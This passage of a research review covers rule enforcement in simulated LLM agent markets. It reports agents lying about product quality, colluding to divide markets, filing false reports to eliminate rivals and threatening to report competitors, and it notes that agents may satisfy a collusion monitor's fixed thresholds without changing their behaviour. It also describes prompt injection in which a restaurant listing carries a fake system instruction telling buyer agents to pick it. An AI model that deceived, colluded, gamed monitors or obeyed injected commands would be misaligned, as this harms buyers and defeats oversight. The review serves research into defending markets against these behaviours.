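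The global reputation score had a more obvious flaw, because every agent started with a perfect 1.0. Each completed trade moved the score a tenth of the way towards 1, and each defection moved it a tenth of the way towards 0. A new defector therefore looked as trustworthy as the best trader in the market, and still scored 0.53 after cheating six partners in a row. Friedman and Resnick, in their analysis of easily replaced names, recommend that newcomers instead start under suspicion and earn trust.

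### Two verdicts on contracts

The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717 when contracts were available. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts they drew up, let another 725 expire, and breached 21% of those that came due. Ng and Shen explain that agents saw the penalty clause as a risk, and that negotiating, reviewing and signing gave them more chances to back out. Agents that would have delivered anyway gained nothing from the extra steps. The fixed penalty may also have been too small for large trades, since an agent that withholds three units it can trade elsewhere gains 9 but pays a penalty of 6.

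But total gains fell by only 7%, so the remaining trades must have been larger or more reliable. Agents also made a third fewer trades under mediation than under communication only, yet honest agents gained much more. A marketplace that judges its rules by the number of transactions could easily choose the wrong ones.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reached the opposite conclusion about contracts. Six models played four short games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and each was told to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which more successful models gradually replace the others, as might happen if operators kept switching to whichever model earned most.

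| Rule | What it adds to the game | Average result | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with a record of their recent games | 23–32% | – |
| Repetition | The same partners each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on what they do | 80% | 100% |

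A contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets nothing. If the players agree that a lone defector must pay its victim 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, regardless of what the other does.

Contracts did better than mediation mainly because two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Once the players had accepted a contract, the right move was easy to see. After the population adapted, mediation and contracts did equally well.

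The two studies used different kinds of contract. Tewolde and colleagues had the players vote on a single contract for the whole group, and its payments were automatic once everyone accepted. Ng and Shen's agents negotiated a separate contract for each trade and could always trade without one. Contracts also had more room to improve behavior in the short games, where most models defected almost every time unless a rule stopped them. Both results make sense if contracts work well when they are standard and automatic, and badly when every small trade needs its own negotiation. A marketplace for freight files could attach the same contract terms to every listing.

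Even when a contract is enforced, one side can do better than the other. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, although Claude's figure is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice while the population still included defectors.

### Reputation with and without a choice of partner

Reputation had the weakest effect of any rule in the short games. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They also did worse when the record included the partners' earlier partners (23%) than when it did not (32%). In theory, the longer record should help models tell a justified refusal from a breach, but these models may not have been able to use it well.

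*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) reports a much stronger effect. Its system, RepuNet, connects 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner and scores the partner between −1 and 1. It also decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to keep the link between them. The table shows cooperation at the end of each scenario, averaged over five runs.

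| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Partner choice is the most likely reason for the difference. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so a known defector always got another game. In RepuNet, cooperative agents formed clusters and cut their links to defectors. Ng and Shen's results also support this explanation, since honest agents received 1105 with public scores alone and 1352 when agents could also change neighbours. A market that publishes records but assigns sellers to buyers automatically would lose much of the benefit of publishing them.

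RepuNet's agents also had other reasons to cooperate. Some started with a preference for the common good, and the system regularly prompted each agent to describe its own reputation. Muralidharan and colleagues found that merely asking agents about norms raises contributions. Defectors in RepuNet also could not escape their records by taking new names.

In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, much like ratings on the online labour market where nearly everyone has five stars. Agents learn little about bad partners from praise for good ones, which may be why removing gossip made so little difference.

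### Sellers with something to hide

The goods in Ng and Shen's market were all alike, so sellers could cheat only by not delivering. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, let sellers lie about quality instead. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o. A high-quality product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns 6 instead of 4, and the buyer, who learns the true quality only after paying, loses 4.

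In a market with ratings as the only safeguard, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers in every round how they would handle five known weaknesses of reputation systems. They kept the questions out of the sellers' memory. The share of answers that chose to exploit each weakness was as follows:

| Weakness | Would exploit it |
|---|---|
| No future ratings to worry about in the final round | 100% |
| A new identity erases bad reviews | 63% |
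| Buyers have no ratings to consult in the opening rounds | 43% |
| Cheap sales build a rating that the seller can exploit later | 23% |
| New ratings take time to appear | 16% |

The experiment hinted at deception without instructing the sellers to deceive. The prompt listed the profit from false advertising next to the profit from honest sales, and every question offered the dishonest plan as option A. The sellers acted on some of these plans. They took a new identity about 11 times per run, and 26% of the items they listed were low-quality products advertised as high-quality.

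Lei and colleagues then compared ratings alone with ratings plus an optional *warrant*. A seller who warrants that a product is high-quality stakes 8 on the claim. A buyer can pay 1 to challenge the claim and takes the stake if it was false. If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of false claims, a warranted lie earns 6 − 8*p* on average, so honesty earns more once *p* exceeds a quarter.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
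|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| False sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

The focus of sellers' written reasoning also shifted, from mainly repairing damaged reputations under ratings alone to quality and truthful marketing under warrants.

The comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost anyone a sale. A seller interested only in profit would therefore lie every time, earning 54 per round from nine low-quality items instead of 16 from honestly selling four high-quality ones. Ten such sellers would have made 5,400 in ten rounds. The GPT-4o sellers made 1,234, so they were either far more honest than profit-seeking sellers would be or poor at finding the best strategy.

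Warrants should not have helped in this market either, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge in their theoretical analysis, since a seller could still lie without attaching one and buyers would still buy. The remaining cheats apparently did lie without warrants, because their 14 false sales earned 84 in total, the full 6 each, with no stakes lost. The other sellers seem to have become more honest without a financial reason, perhaps because the prompt explained warrants in terms of honest and misleading advertising. A model that pursued profit more consistently might ignore warrants until buyers refused to believe claims made without them.

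Some sellers also received messages about financial pressure. With warrants, there were no false sales per run after news of higher platform fees, one after news of an urgent debt, and eight after news of a price war. Eight is only slightly fewer than the ten with ratings alone.

### Buyers that take the first offer

Ostracism and warrants depend on buyers who compare sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied how well buyers' agents compare sellers in a simulated market for restaurants and building contractors. Each buyer's agent received a customer's request, searched for businesses, questioned their agents, and paid for the offer it preferred. The simulation had no reviews or refunds.

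Some businesses tried to manipulate the buyers' agents. They claimed awards they had never won, invented satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, which hides commands in text that the model is supposed to treat as information. One restaurant's listing contained a fake system instruction to always choose it, and another restaurant claimed that the FBI was investigating its competitors. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

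Sellers could also gain an advantage without lying. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. Customers' total gain fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

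These models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But a buyer's agent that accepts the first plausible offer will not benefit from a public blacklist unless it checks the list before paying. A dishonest freight seller could win the sale just by answering faster than the honest ones. The platform could reduce this advantage by holding back offers until several have arrived and removing known cheats from the search results.

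### A public ladder of penalties

Ng and Shen adapted their market's governance rule from a scheme against collusion in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). *Institutional AI* simulates two firms that sell the same two goods and decide each round how much of each to supply. Supplying less of a good raises its price. Earlier work had shown that language models in this position often divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one good, even though they cannot communicate and have not been told to collude.

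The remedy is a *governance graph*, a public file that lists every status a firm can have, what moves it from one status to another, and what each move costs. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back at each stage. A monitoring program checks the public record for four signs:

- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- output that stays unusually similar across firms
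- one firm dominating a good
- a firm concentrating on a single good

The monitor uses fixed thresholds and no language model. When it finds enough evidence, a second program applies the penalty set in the file and records it in a permanent log. Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't sell for several rounds. Firms that return to competitive behaviour earn credits that reduce their fines.

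Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested six pairings of models, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Without any rule, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. The governance graph reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of the runs and lowered the average level of collusion in all six pairings.

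The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. In Milgrom and colleagues' model of the medieval judge, traders foresee the penalty, so the judge never hears a case. These agents seem to have learned partly from being fined, which they could do because they kept notes between rounds.

The results may also overstate the benefit to buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which the monitor also penalised, and the firms received regular notices of what it tracked. The firms could have spread their output more evenly between the two goods while still supplying too little of both. Their total profit fell by only 16%, and fines probably account for part of that drop. The researchers accept that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds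 without changing what matters.

Ng and Shen tested a version of the ladder in a barter market where the regulator could see every defection. The ladder kept honest agents' gains steady as defectors arrived. It also spread those gains more evenly than mediation did, perhaps because it penalised agents who produced or traded too little.

### What guaranteed exchange cannot cover

Mediation performed best in a market where units of a good were interchangeable, so the mediator could verify everything that mattered. The same mediator would not have helped in Lei and colleagues' market, where sellers delivered on time and buyers discovered the poor quality afterwards. If a platform exchanges a payment of 10 for a file of invented freight prices, the buyer still loses 10 even though the platform completed the exchange correctly.

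The buyer could ask to inspect the file first, but a buyer who has read the prices no longer needs to pay for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information in 1962. A trusted program could check the file without showing it to the buyer, for instance by confirming its format and dates. The program would need a separate source of genuine prices to detect convincing fakes.

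The platform could also hold the payment until buyers can check the prices in the files. If they can do so only when their invoices arrive 30 days later, a seller of 100 files per day would be owed 30,000 at any time, after spending 18,000 to make the files. Holding back only part of the payment would burden sellers less, but that part must be large. A seller who invents the prices saves the 6 it costs to make a genuine file. If buyers detect 80% of fakes within the month, the platform must hold back at least 7.50 of the 10 paid for each file to remove that gain. If they detect only half, it must hold 12, which is more than the full payment, so the seller would also have to put down a deposit.

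Many services cannot be delivered all at once. An agent that monitors freight prices for a month must either work before it is paid or be paid first. Daily payments would limit each side's loss to about one day's work or pay. This works well when each day's work is useful by itself, but half a security audit may be worth nothing, and a seller can work carefully for the first week and carelessly after that.

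Some results also depend on luck. If an agent hired to negotiate a discount comes back without one, a mediator that sees only the result can't tell whether the supplier refused or the agent barely tried.

Harm can also follow a completed exchange. A freight agent may need the buyer's shipping routes and customer list, which it can copy and sell months later. By then the mediator has released the payment, so the buyer has to rely on a penalty that can still be imposed on the agent's operator.

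## Simulations with false reports and dishonest platforms

In the simulated markets of the previous section, whoever enforced the rules was honest. Two research teams dropped this assumption in 2026. One let dishonest agents file complaints against honest ones, and the other let the company that hosted the platform cheat.

### Reports as a weapon

In the simulations of Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and a report could remove the accused agent for good. The researchers tried this in three settings, for up to 15 rounds each:

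- Marketing agents wrote advertisements and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. Their rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, banned deceptive claims among other things.
- Chatbots answered the same request in pairs, and simulated users picked the better answer. Their rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- Fishing agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 per round, and the fish that remained bred. The rules called for sustainable catches and honest reporting.

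Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. In some runs, the bad agents had a prompt to win at all costs, which sometimes included a hint that reports could eliminate rivals. In others, Ye and Steinhardt used no such prompt but had trained the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

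At first, the platform removed an agent after a single report. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, although they were instructed to comply. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed so many false reports that the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained them to file false reports. One said it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

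In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to rivals being interchangeable in the other two settings. A marketing agent gains votes when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor was honest. In the fishery, each agent's catch depends on how the others behave. If 20 agents each take the maximum, they reduce the lake from 3,000 fish to 1,000 in one round and empty it in the next, so even a selfish agent has reason to report those that overfish.

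This is plausible but probably incomplete, because removing even a moderate fisher leaves more fish for everyone else. Overfishing is also easy to spot, since each agent sees what all the others caught. Differences in how many agents broke the rules don't explain the result, at least for the chatbots. In the samples the researchers examined most closely, their judge found violations by about 55% of agents in both the chatbot and fishing settings, so random accusations would have been about equally accurate in each.

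The chatbots rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers told them to consider their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken any rules. Mentioning the two together may have encouraged false reports. But good and bad agents received the same instruction, and the bad ones made a much larger share of false reports.

Agents told only to win aggressively behaved differently from the badly trained ones. They filed somewhat more false reports than good agents in the first two settings and many more in the fishery, where they got most of the agents removed within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the trained agents adapted to the setting, while the prompted ones attacked everyone.

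Sellers of freight data are interchangeable, like the marketing agents. A buyer is more like the fishing agent because it loses if honest sellers disappear. This supports Ali and Miller's view that buyers' reports are more useful than rival sellers'.

### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for handling reports. *Naive* is the rule described above, which removes everyone who is reported.

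Under *Checked*, the platform sends each report to a small language model that acts as a judge. Given the rules, the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, the model outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. The platform removes the accused only if the output is 1. An agent that files a false report loses nothing and can try again next round, and the platform pays for every check.

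*Backfire* adds a rule that the platform removes any agent whose report the judge rejects. This deters liars but can also remove honest agents. If an honest agent files one report per round and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of them, the agent has a 54% chance of removal within 15 rounds.

*RepVote* gives each reporter a reliability score based on its past reports. If the judge has confirmed *v* of them and rejected *f*, the score is

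(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 0.67. When it accuses a seller, the platform adds 0.67 to the seller's suspicion score. The judge checks the case once suspicion reaches 0.67, so a single report from a new agent is enough. If reporters have scores of 0.375, two of them would have to accuse the same seller to trigger a check. After the check, the platform updates the scores of everyone whose report contributed and resets the seller's suspicion score to zero.

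A dishonest agent can protect its score under RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. *EscRepVote* makes this harder in two ways. It counts a false report three times as heavily as a valid one, and it makes each further false report heavier still. The first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second 6 and the third 9, which gives

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

RepVote gives a reporter with four valid reports and two false ones a score of 6/9, or 0.67, the same as a newcomer's. A fixed threefold penalty gives 6/13, or 0.46, and EscRepVote gives 6/16, or 0.375. The table also gives two results that follow from Ye and Steinhardt's formulas. The last column shows how many of an agent's 300 reports could be false without its score ever falling below 0.67.

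| Penalty for false reports | Score after 4 valid and 2 false | Valid reports needed to offset 2 false ones | Most false reports in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (RepVote) | 0.67 | 4 | 100 |
| Three times the weight | 0.46 | 12 | 42 |
| Three times, and rising (EscRepVote) | 0.375 | 18 | 9 |

The rising penalty can badly hurt honest auditors who file many reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the score of any agent that keeps making a fixed share of false reports eventually falls to zero, however small that share is. An honest auditor who files 1,000 reports, 90% of them correct, ends up with a score of 0.06, while a liar who files ten reports, half of them false, has 0.13. With the fixed threefold penalty, the auditor's score would be 0.75. A rule that worked well for 15 rounds could therefore silence the most active honest reporters in a market that runs for years.

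Letting agents register new names easily would undermine both reliability scores. A liar whose score has fallen can register again and start at 0.67, which is enough to trigger a check by itself. If each false report comes from a new name, EscRepVote protects honest agents no better than Checked does. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations had no newcomers, so they did not test this.

### How the rules performed

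Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by the ratio of violators to innocent agents it removed. Removing agents at random would score 1. They tested four kinds of bad agent in each of three settings. The table shows six of the 12 combinations, each averaged over eight sets of random choices.

| Rule | Marketing, badly trained | Chatbots, badly trained | Fishery, badly trained | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
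|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77. Backfire had the second-best result in the table and also the worst. It works well when bad agents lie constantly, because their false reports get them removed. With the badly trained chatbots it scored 0.72, which is worse than removing agents at random. Backfire removed honest agents when their reports were rejected, whether the agent or the judge had made the mistake. Under EscRepVote, a rejected report lowers the reporter's influence but never gets the reporter removed.

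EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations, because reports from known liars no longer reached the judge. In the other four, it needed up to 71% more.

Small differences between the scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with only four sets of random choices, its score for the badly trained marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. With false reports weighted at 1, 3, 5 and 7, one chatbot score was 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, respectively. The researchers attributed this variation to chance. The results support checking reports and tracking who lies, but they do not show how large the penalty should be.

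All five rules also depend on agents volunteering reports. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents were trained on rewards that they earned as a group. As training went on, they continued to recognise misconduct and refused to take part in it, but they reported it to humans less often in two of three scenarios. This may be because the training never rewarded them for telling outsiders. If so, a purchasing agent trained only to buy cheaply might also seldom file complaints.

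### When the judge is a language model

Reports in these simulations were judged by Qwen3-0.6B, a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the main agents it judged. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because a large model would be too expensive to run on every report. They used a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, to find out which agents had actually broken the rules.

That second model also made mistakes. It agreed with a still stronger model on 81% to 89% of the agents, depending on the setting, and missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger model identified. It could read the agents' private reasoning, which the small judge could not. Some of the violators that a rule failed to remove may therefore have done nothing that a real platform could have recognized as a violation.

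The researchers did not let agents attack the judge, though agents in a market would have a strong incentive to. A dishonest seller could hide instructions to the judge in its product description, as restaurants in Magentic Marketplace hid instructions to buyers' agents. A dishonest reporter could hide them in the reason it gives for its complaint.

A judge can also mistake an honest complaint for a lie. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where this happened. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, working, talking, voting and making laws. The researchers asked a language model to find deception in everything the agents did and said, then checked its findings against the town's records. In a town whose agents ran on different models, they confirmed 12 of the judge's 28 accusations, found seven to be wrong, and could not settle the other nine from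 the records. Some of the wrong accusations were against agents who had truthfully reported a theft or arson. Under Backfire, such a judge could remove the victim of a crime for reporting it.

The records were most useful for checking claims about money. In a town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, none committed theft, violence or arson, but in 18 confirmed cases an agent begged for credits by pretending to have none. The ledger of balances exposed these lies, which a check for forbidden actions alone would have missed.

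### Refusing an act or punishing it

The original Emergence World had rules against crime, but nothing enforced them. Fortune (2026) reported that the town run on Grok had 183 crimes and that all its agents died within four days. They seem to have died from running out of energy, which agents must buy, and not from the crimes.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt this town to compare ways of enforcing its rules. They have an interest in the outcome because they developed CoordX, the system they were testing. Two of them designed its protocol for shared records, and all three designed the rules layer on top. To limit bias, they registered their hypotheses before each study, reported every run and published the code.

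Their town had ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could use 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The studies are therefore less direct evidence about trade than Ng and Shen's barter market, but they also test a corrupt enforcer, which the barter market did not.

CoordX turns each action into an entry that the agent signs cryptographically, and a published rule determines whether the entry is valid. If the rule forbids intimidation, the software refuses the entry and the victim never experiences the act. Without such a rule, the act goes ahead, but the signed entry can later serve as evidence for a sanction.

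In Study 1, the strict rule blocked all 87 attempted crimes in three runs. One town still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Signing every action without enforcing anything made no clear difference to crime. Towns with signed actions averaged 8.7 crimes and those without averaged 12.3, but there were only three runs of each and the results varied widely. The researchers also tried rules that allowed a limited number of crimes of each type. The limits held, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. If a market blocked only the most common fraud, agents might similarly switch to other kinds.

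Study 2 compared prevention with sanctions, using five runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the report led to a sanction if their testimony proved the crime. In another, the signed record provided the proof.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 |
| Sanctions, proof by witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 |
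| Sanctions, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Refusal in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent named Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in this study. Total crime was higher with sanctions than without them, but the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions were possible, and fewest when proof was certain. The numbers are small, and they may reflect what agents read about enforcement in their prompts more than the effect of any actual sanctions. Still, they suggest that the threat of sanctions deterred most agents but not Anchor.

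Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do it. A market that makes buyers fill in a long form to report a problem with a 50-cent purchase would probably get few reports too.

### Certain proof and an offender who carried on

Agents in Study 3 could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes they reported rose to about a third. With the signed record, 36 of 39 reports (92%) led to proof, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) when proof depended on witnesses. The towns with the record also had fewer crimes (118 versus 154) and did better in four of five paired runs.

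The difference between 92% and 42% comes mostly from the study's design. The researchers set the chance that testimony would prove a crime to match New South Wales police figures, which ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. They did not test how well witnesses remember or persuade. With the signed record, every report that matched a real crime succeeded automatically. The study therefore shows what might follow from better proof, but not how much better a signed record would be in practice.

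Better proof did not stop Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The typical gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the sanctions did not change the offender's behaviour, and that the fall in crime came from the other agents. Their figures only partly support the second conclusion, because Anchor's crimes fell by 19, from 126 with witnesses to 107 with the record, while the other agents' crimes fell by 17, from 28 to 11. The other agents' drop was much larger in proportion, but either drop could be due to chance.

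Anchor's persistence also doesn't show that sanctions can't deter agents, because an offender who calculated carefully would have carried on too. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's wages, and a proven report took away 210. As in the file trade, the chance of a sanction had to exceed 80/210, or 38%, to make crime unprofitable. Agents reported only about 33% of crimes, so the expected penalty was 69 points even with certain proof, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses.

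Anchor probably didn't weigh the consequences of being reported, since its written reasoning treated reports as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. But the sanctions fell on the agent, and nobody in the simulation who could edit its profile had anything to lose. If Anchor had been a seller's agent whose fines came out of its operator's account, the operator could have deleted the instruction to create conflict.

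Agents that reported crimes also became victims. In Study 2, after a proven report, the offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters when proof came from witnesses and 33 when it came from the record, 25 of them in a single run. In Study 3, the counts were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, but the counts do not establish a motive. These crimes make up 10% to 14% of all the crimes in those runs, and an offender choosing at random among nine possible victims would pick any given one 11% of the time. To test for retribution, researchers would have to compare attacks on the same agents before and after they reported.

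The risk is still worth taking seriously, since eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who complained. Ye and Steinhardt's platform did not tell agents who had reported them, which prevents the simplest form of retaliation. But a few of their badly trained agents pressured competitors by threatening to report them, so protecting reporters can also protect extortionists. Refusing an act in advance avoids both problems because nobody has to report it.

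### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and kept the only log, so an ordinary central database could have done as well as CoordX. Study 4 removed this advantage by dividing the agents among three organisations, A, B and C, and having C host the platform. Anchor belonged to C. The rules prohibited crimes, and agents could report any that got through.

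In some runs, C cheated by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from the log, and filing a false report against a random agent of A or B every four hours. The researchers programmed this behaviour, so the study provides no evidence about how likely a real host is to cheat.

The alternative arrangement had no host. Each organisation checked every entry on its own computer, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the proposing agent's accepted the entry. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the crime in its copy of the record. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

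| Arrangement | Crimes | Crimes refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host worked as well as the shared record. The cheating host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions. With the shared record, C claimed its agents' crimes were valid, but A and B refused them.

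These outcomes follow directly from the rules of each arrangement, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. Under the shared record, nobody asked C to approve its own agents' actions, so its lies could not affect the result. The study confirms that the software worked as designed against these three cheats. It does not show that the protocol can withstand a determined attacker, because the agents could not attack it and no outside auditor had yet examined it.

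The agents' response to the cheating host was not determined in advance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the agents of A and B to stop filing useless complaints or to strike back, but they did neither. Their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, and no agent proposed removing an agent of C, although the town's voting rules allowed it.

This is a problem for theories in which traders keep an enforcer honest by threatening to leave. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, for instance, the community stops cooperating with enforcers who fail to act. The simulated agents had no rival platform to move to and only two days to learn, and their prompt included false assurances that the system blocked crimes and verified reports. Agents with better information and another platform to join might behave differently. Until someone tests this, operators should check for themselves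 whether a platform upholds valid complaints, for instance by comparing its decisions with their own delivery records.

### Whom each design has to trust

In Ye and Steinhardt's design, traders have to trust the platform, because it runs the judge, keeps the reliability scores and carries out the removals. A dishonest platform could reject every complaint about a favoured seller. Under EscRepVote, each rejection would also lower the complaining agent's score, so a rule that protects sellers from false reports could help the platform suppress honest ones. After two rejected reports, a new reporter's score would be 2/12, or 0.17, and it would take four such victims together to trigger another check.

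CoordX spreads this trust among the organisations that check the record. One honest checker is enough to stop a forbidden act or a false conviction. But under the rule in Study 4, one dishonest checker can block a legitimate act, or protect a guilty ally by denying that it found the evidence. C never tried either. Unanimous approval would be unworkable in a market with thousands of operators, since a single offline computer could stop all trade. A smaller group of checkers would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose the group, and an operator with many false names might fill it.

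The program that ran the simulated town was also honest, and it carried out whatever the checkers approved. In the file trade, whoever controls the money has this role. If the buyer, seller and checkers agree that a refund is due but one company holds the payment and refuses to release it, their agreement proves that the company is cheating, but the buyer still doesn't get its 10 back.

The two designs cover different breaches. A language model can judge whether an advertisement is misleading, though it will make mistakes. A CoordX rule always produces the same result for the same entries, so everyone can check it. However, it can block only what it can identify exactly. Intimidation was easy to block because agents used a separate tool for it. Agents could still insult or mislead one another in ordinary messages, and the researchers did not measure how often they did.

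A market could combine the two by putting reports and verdicts on a shared record. Anyone could then recalculate the reliability scores and see if the platform had changed one. They would still have to trust the verdicts, unless several independent judges examined each case.

### What a shared record can prove

A shared record can prove who signed an entry and which earlier entries it refers to. If the seller signs an offer of "last month's freight prices for 10" and the buyer signs an acceptance of that exact offer, neither can later claim the terms were different. If the seller also puts a digital fingerprint of the file on the record, a checker can confirm which file the seller promised to deliver.

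*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026), which describes the rules layer, explains that a rule can use only the entries it has. It has no access to a clock, so a delivery deadline needs a named party to sign an entry saying that time is up, and the others have to rely on that party. It also cannot check the freight prices against real invoices. In the simulated town, the signed entry was itself the crime, but in the file trade the breach is usually something missing from the record or false in the file.

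A rule also cannot stop two entries that conflict. If a seller promises exclusive use of a file to two buyers at the same moment, each promise can be valid on its own because neither refers to the other. The record will later show the conflict, and a court or platform could use it as evidence, but both buyers may have paid by then.

Even a genuine signature may not bind the company behind an agent. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, work through the case of an airline whose agent books rooms for stranded passengers at three competing hotels. A signed acceptance shows which account agreed to the price, but not that the airline had authorised its agent to spend that much or that the hotel had set the rooms aside. Each needs separate evidence, tied to the exact version of the offer that the agent accepted.

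Their example also shows how confidentiality limits outside enforcement. The hotels must not see one another's prices, so each can read only its own exchange with the airline in the shared record, while the airline can read all three. If the airline lied to one hotel about a rival's offer, no other hotel could expose it. The parties could give an auditor access to all three exchanges, but they would then have to trust the auditor with their prices.

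## Measurements of live agent registries and trades

The ERC-8004 registries, a shared public record of agents and their conduct, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Anyone can read every entry, so researchers can see how operators use names and ratings that cost little to create outside an experiment.

### What the three registries record

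| Registry | What it records | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, with its owner, its payment wallet and a link to a registration file | Whether the file exists, whether it is accurate, and whether the agent works |
| Reputation | Numerical ratings with up to two labels each, and the address that gave them | What the numbers mean, whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent, how to combine ratings, and how to exclude fake ones |
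| Validation | Verdicts from independent checkers of an agent's work | Who does the checking, and by what method |

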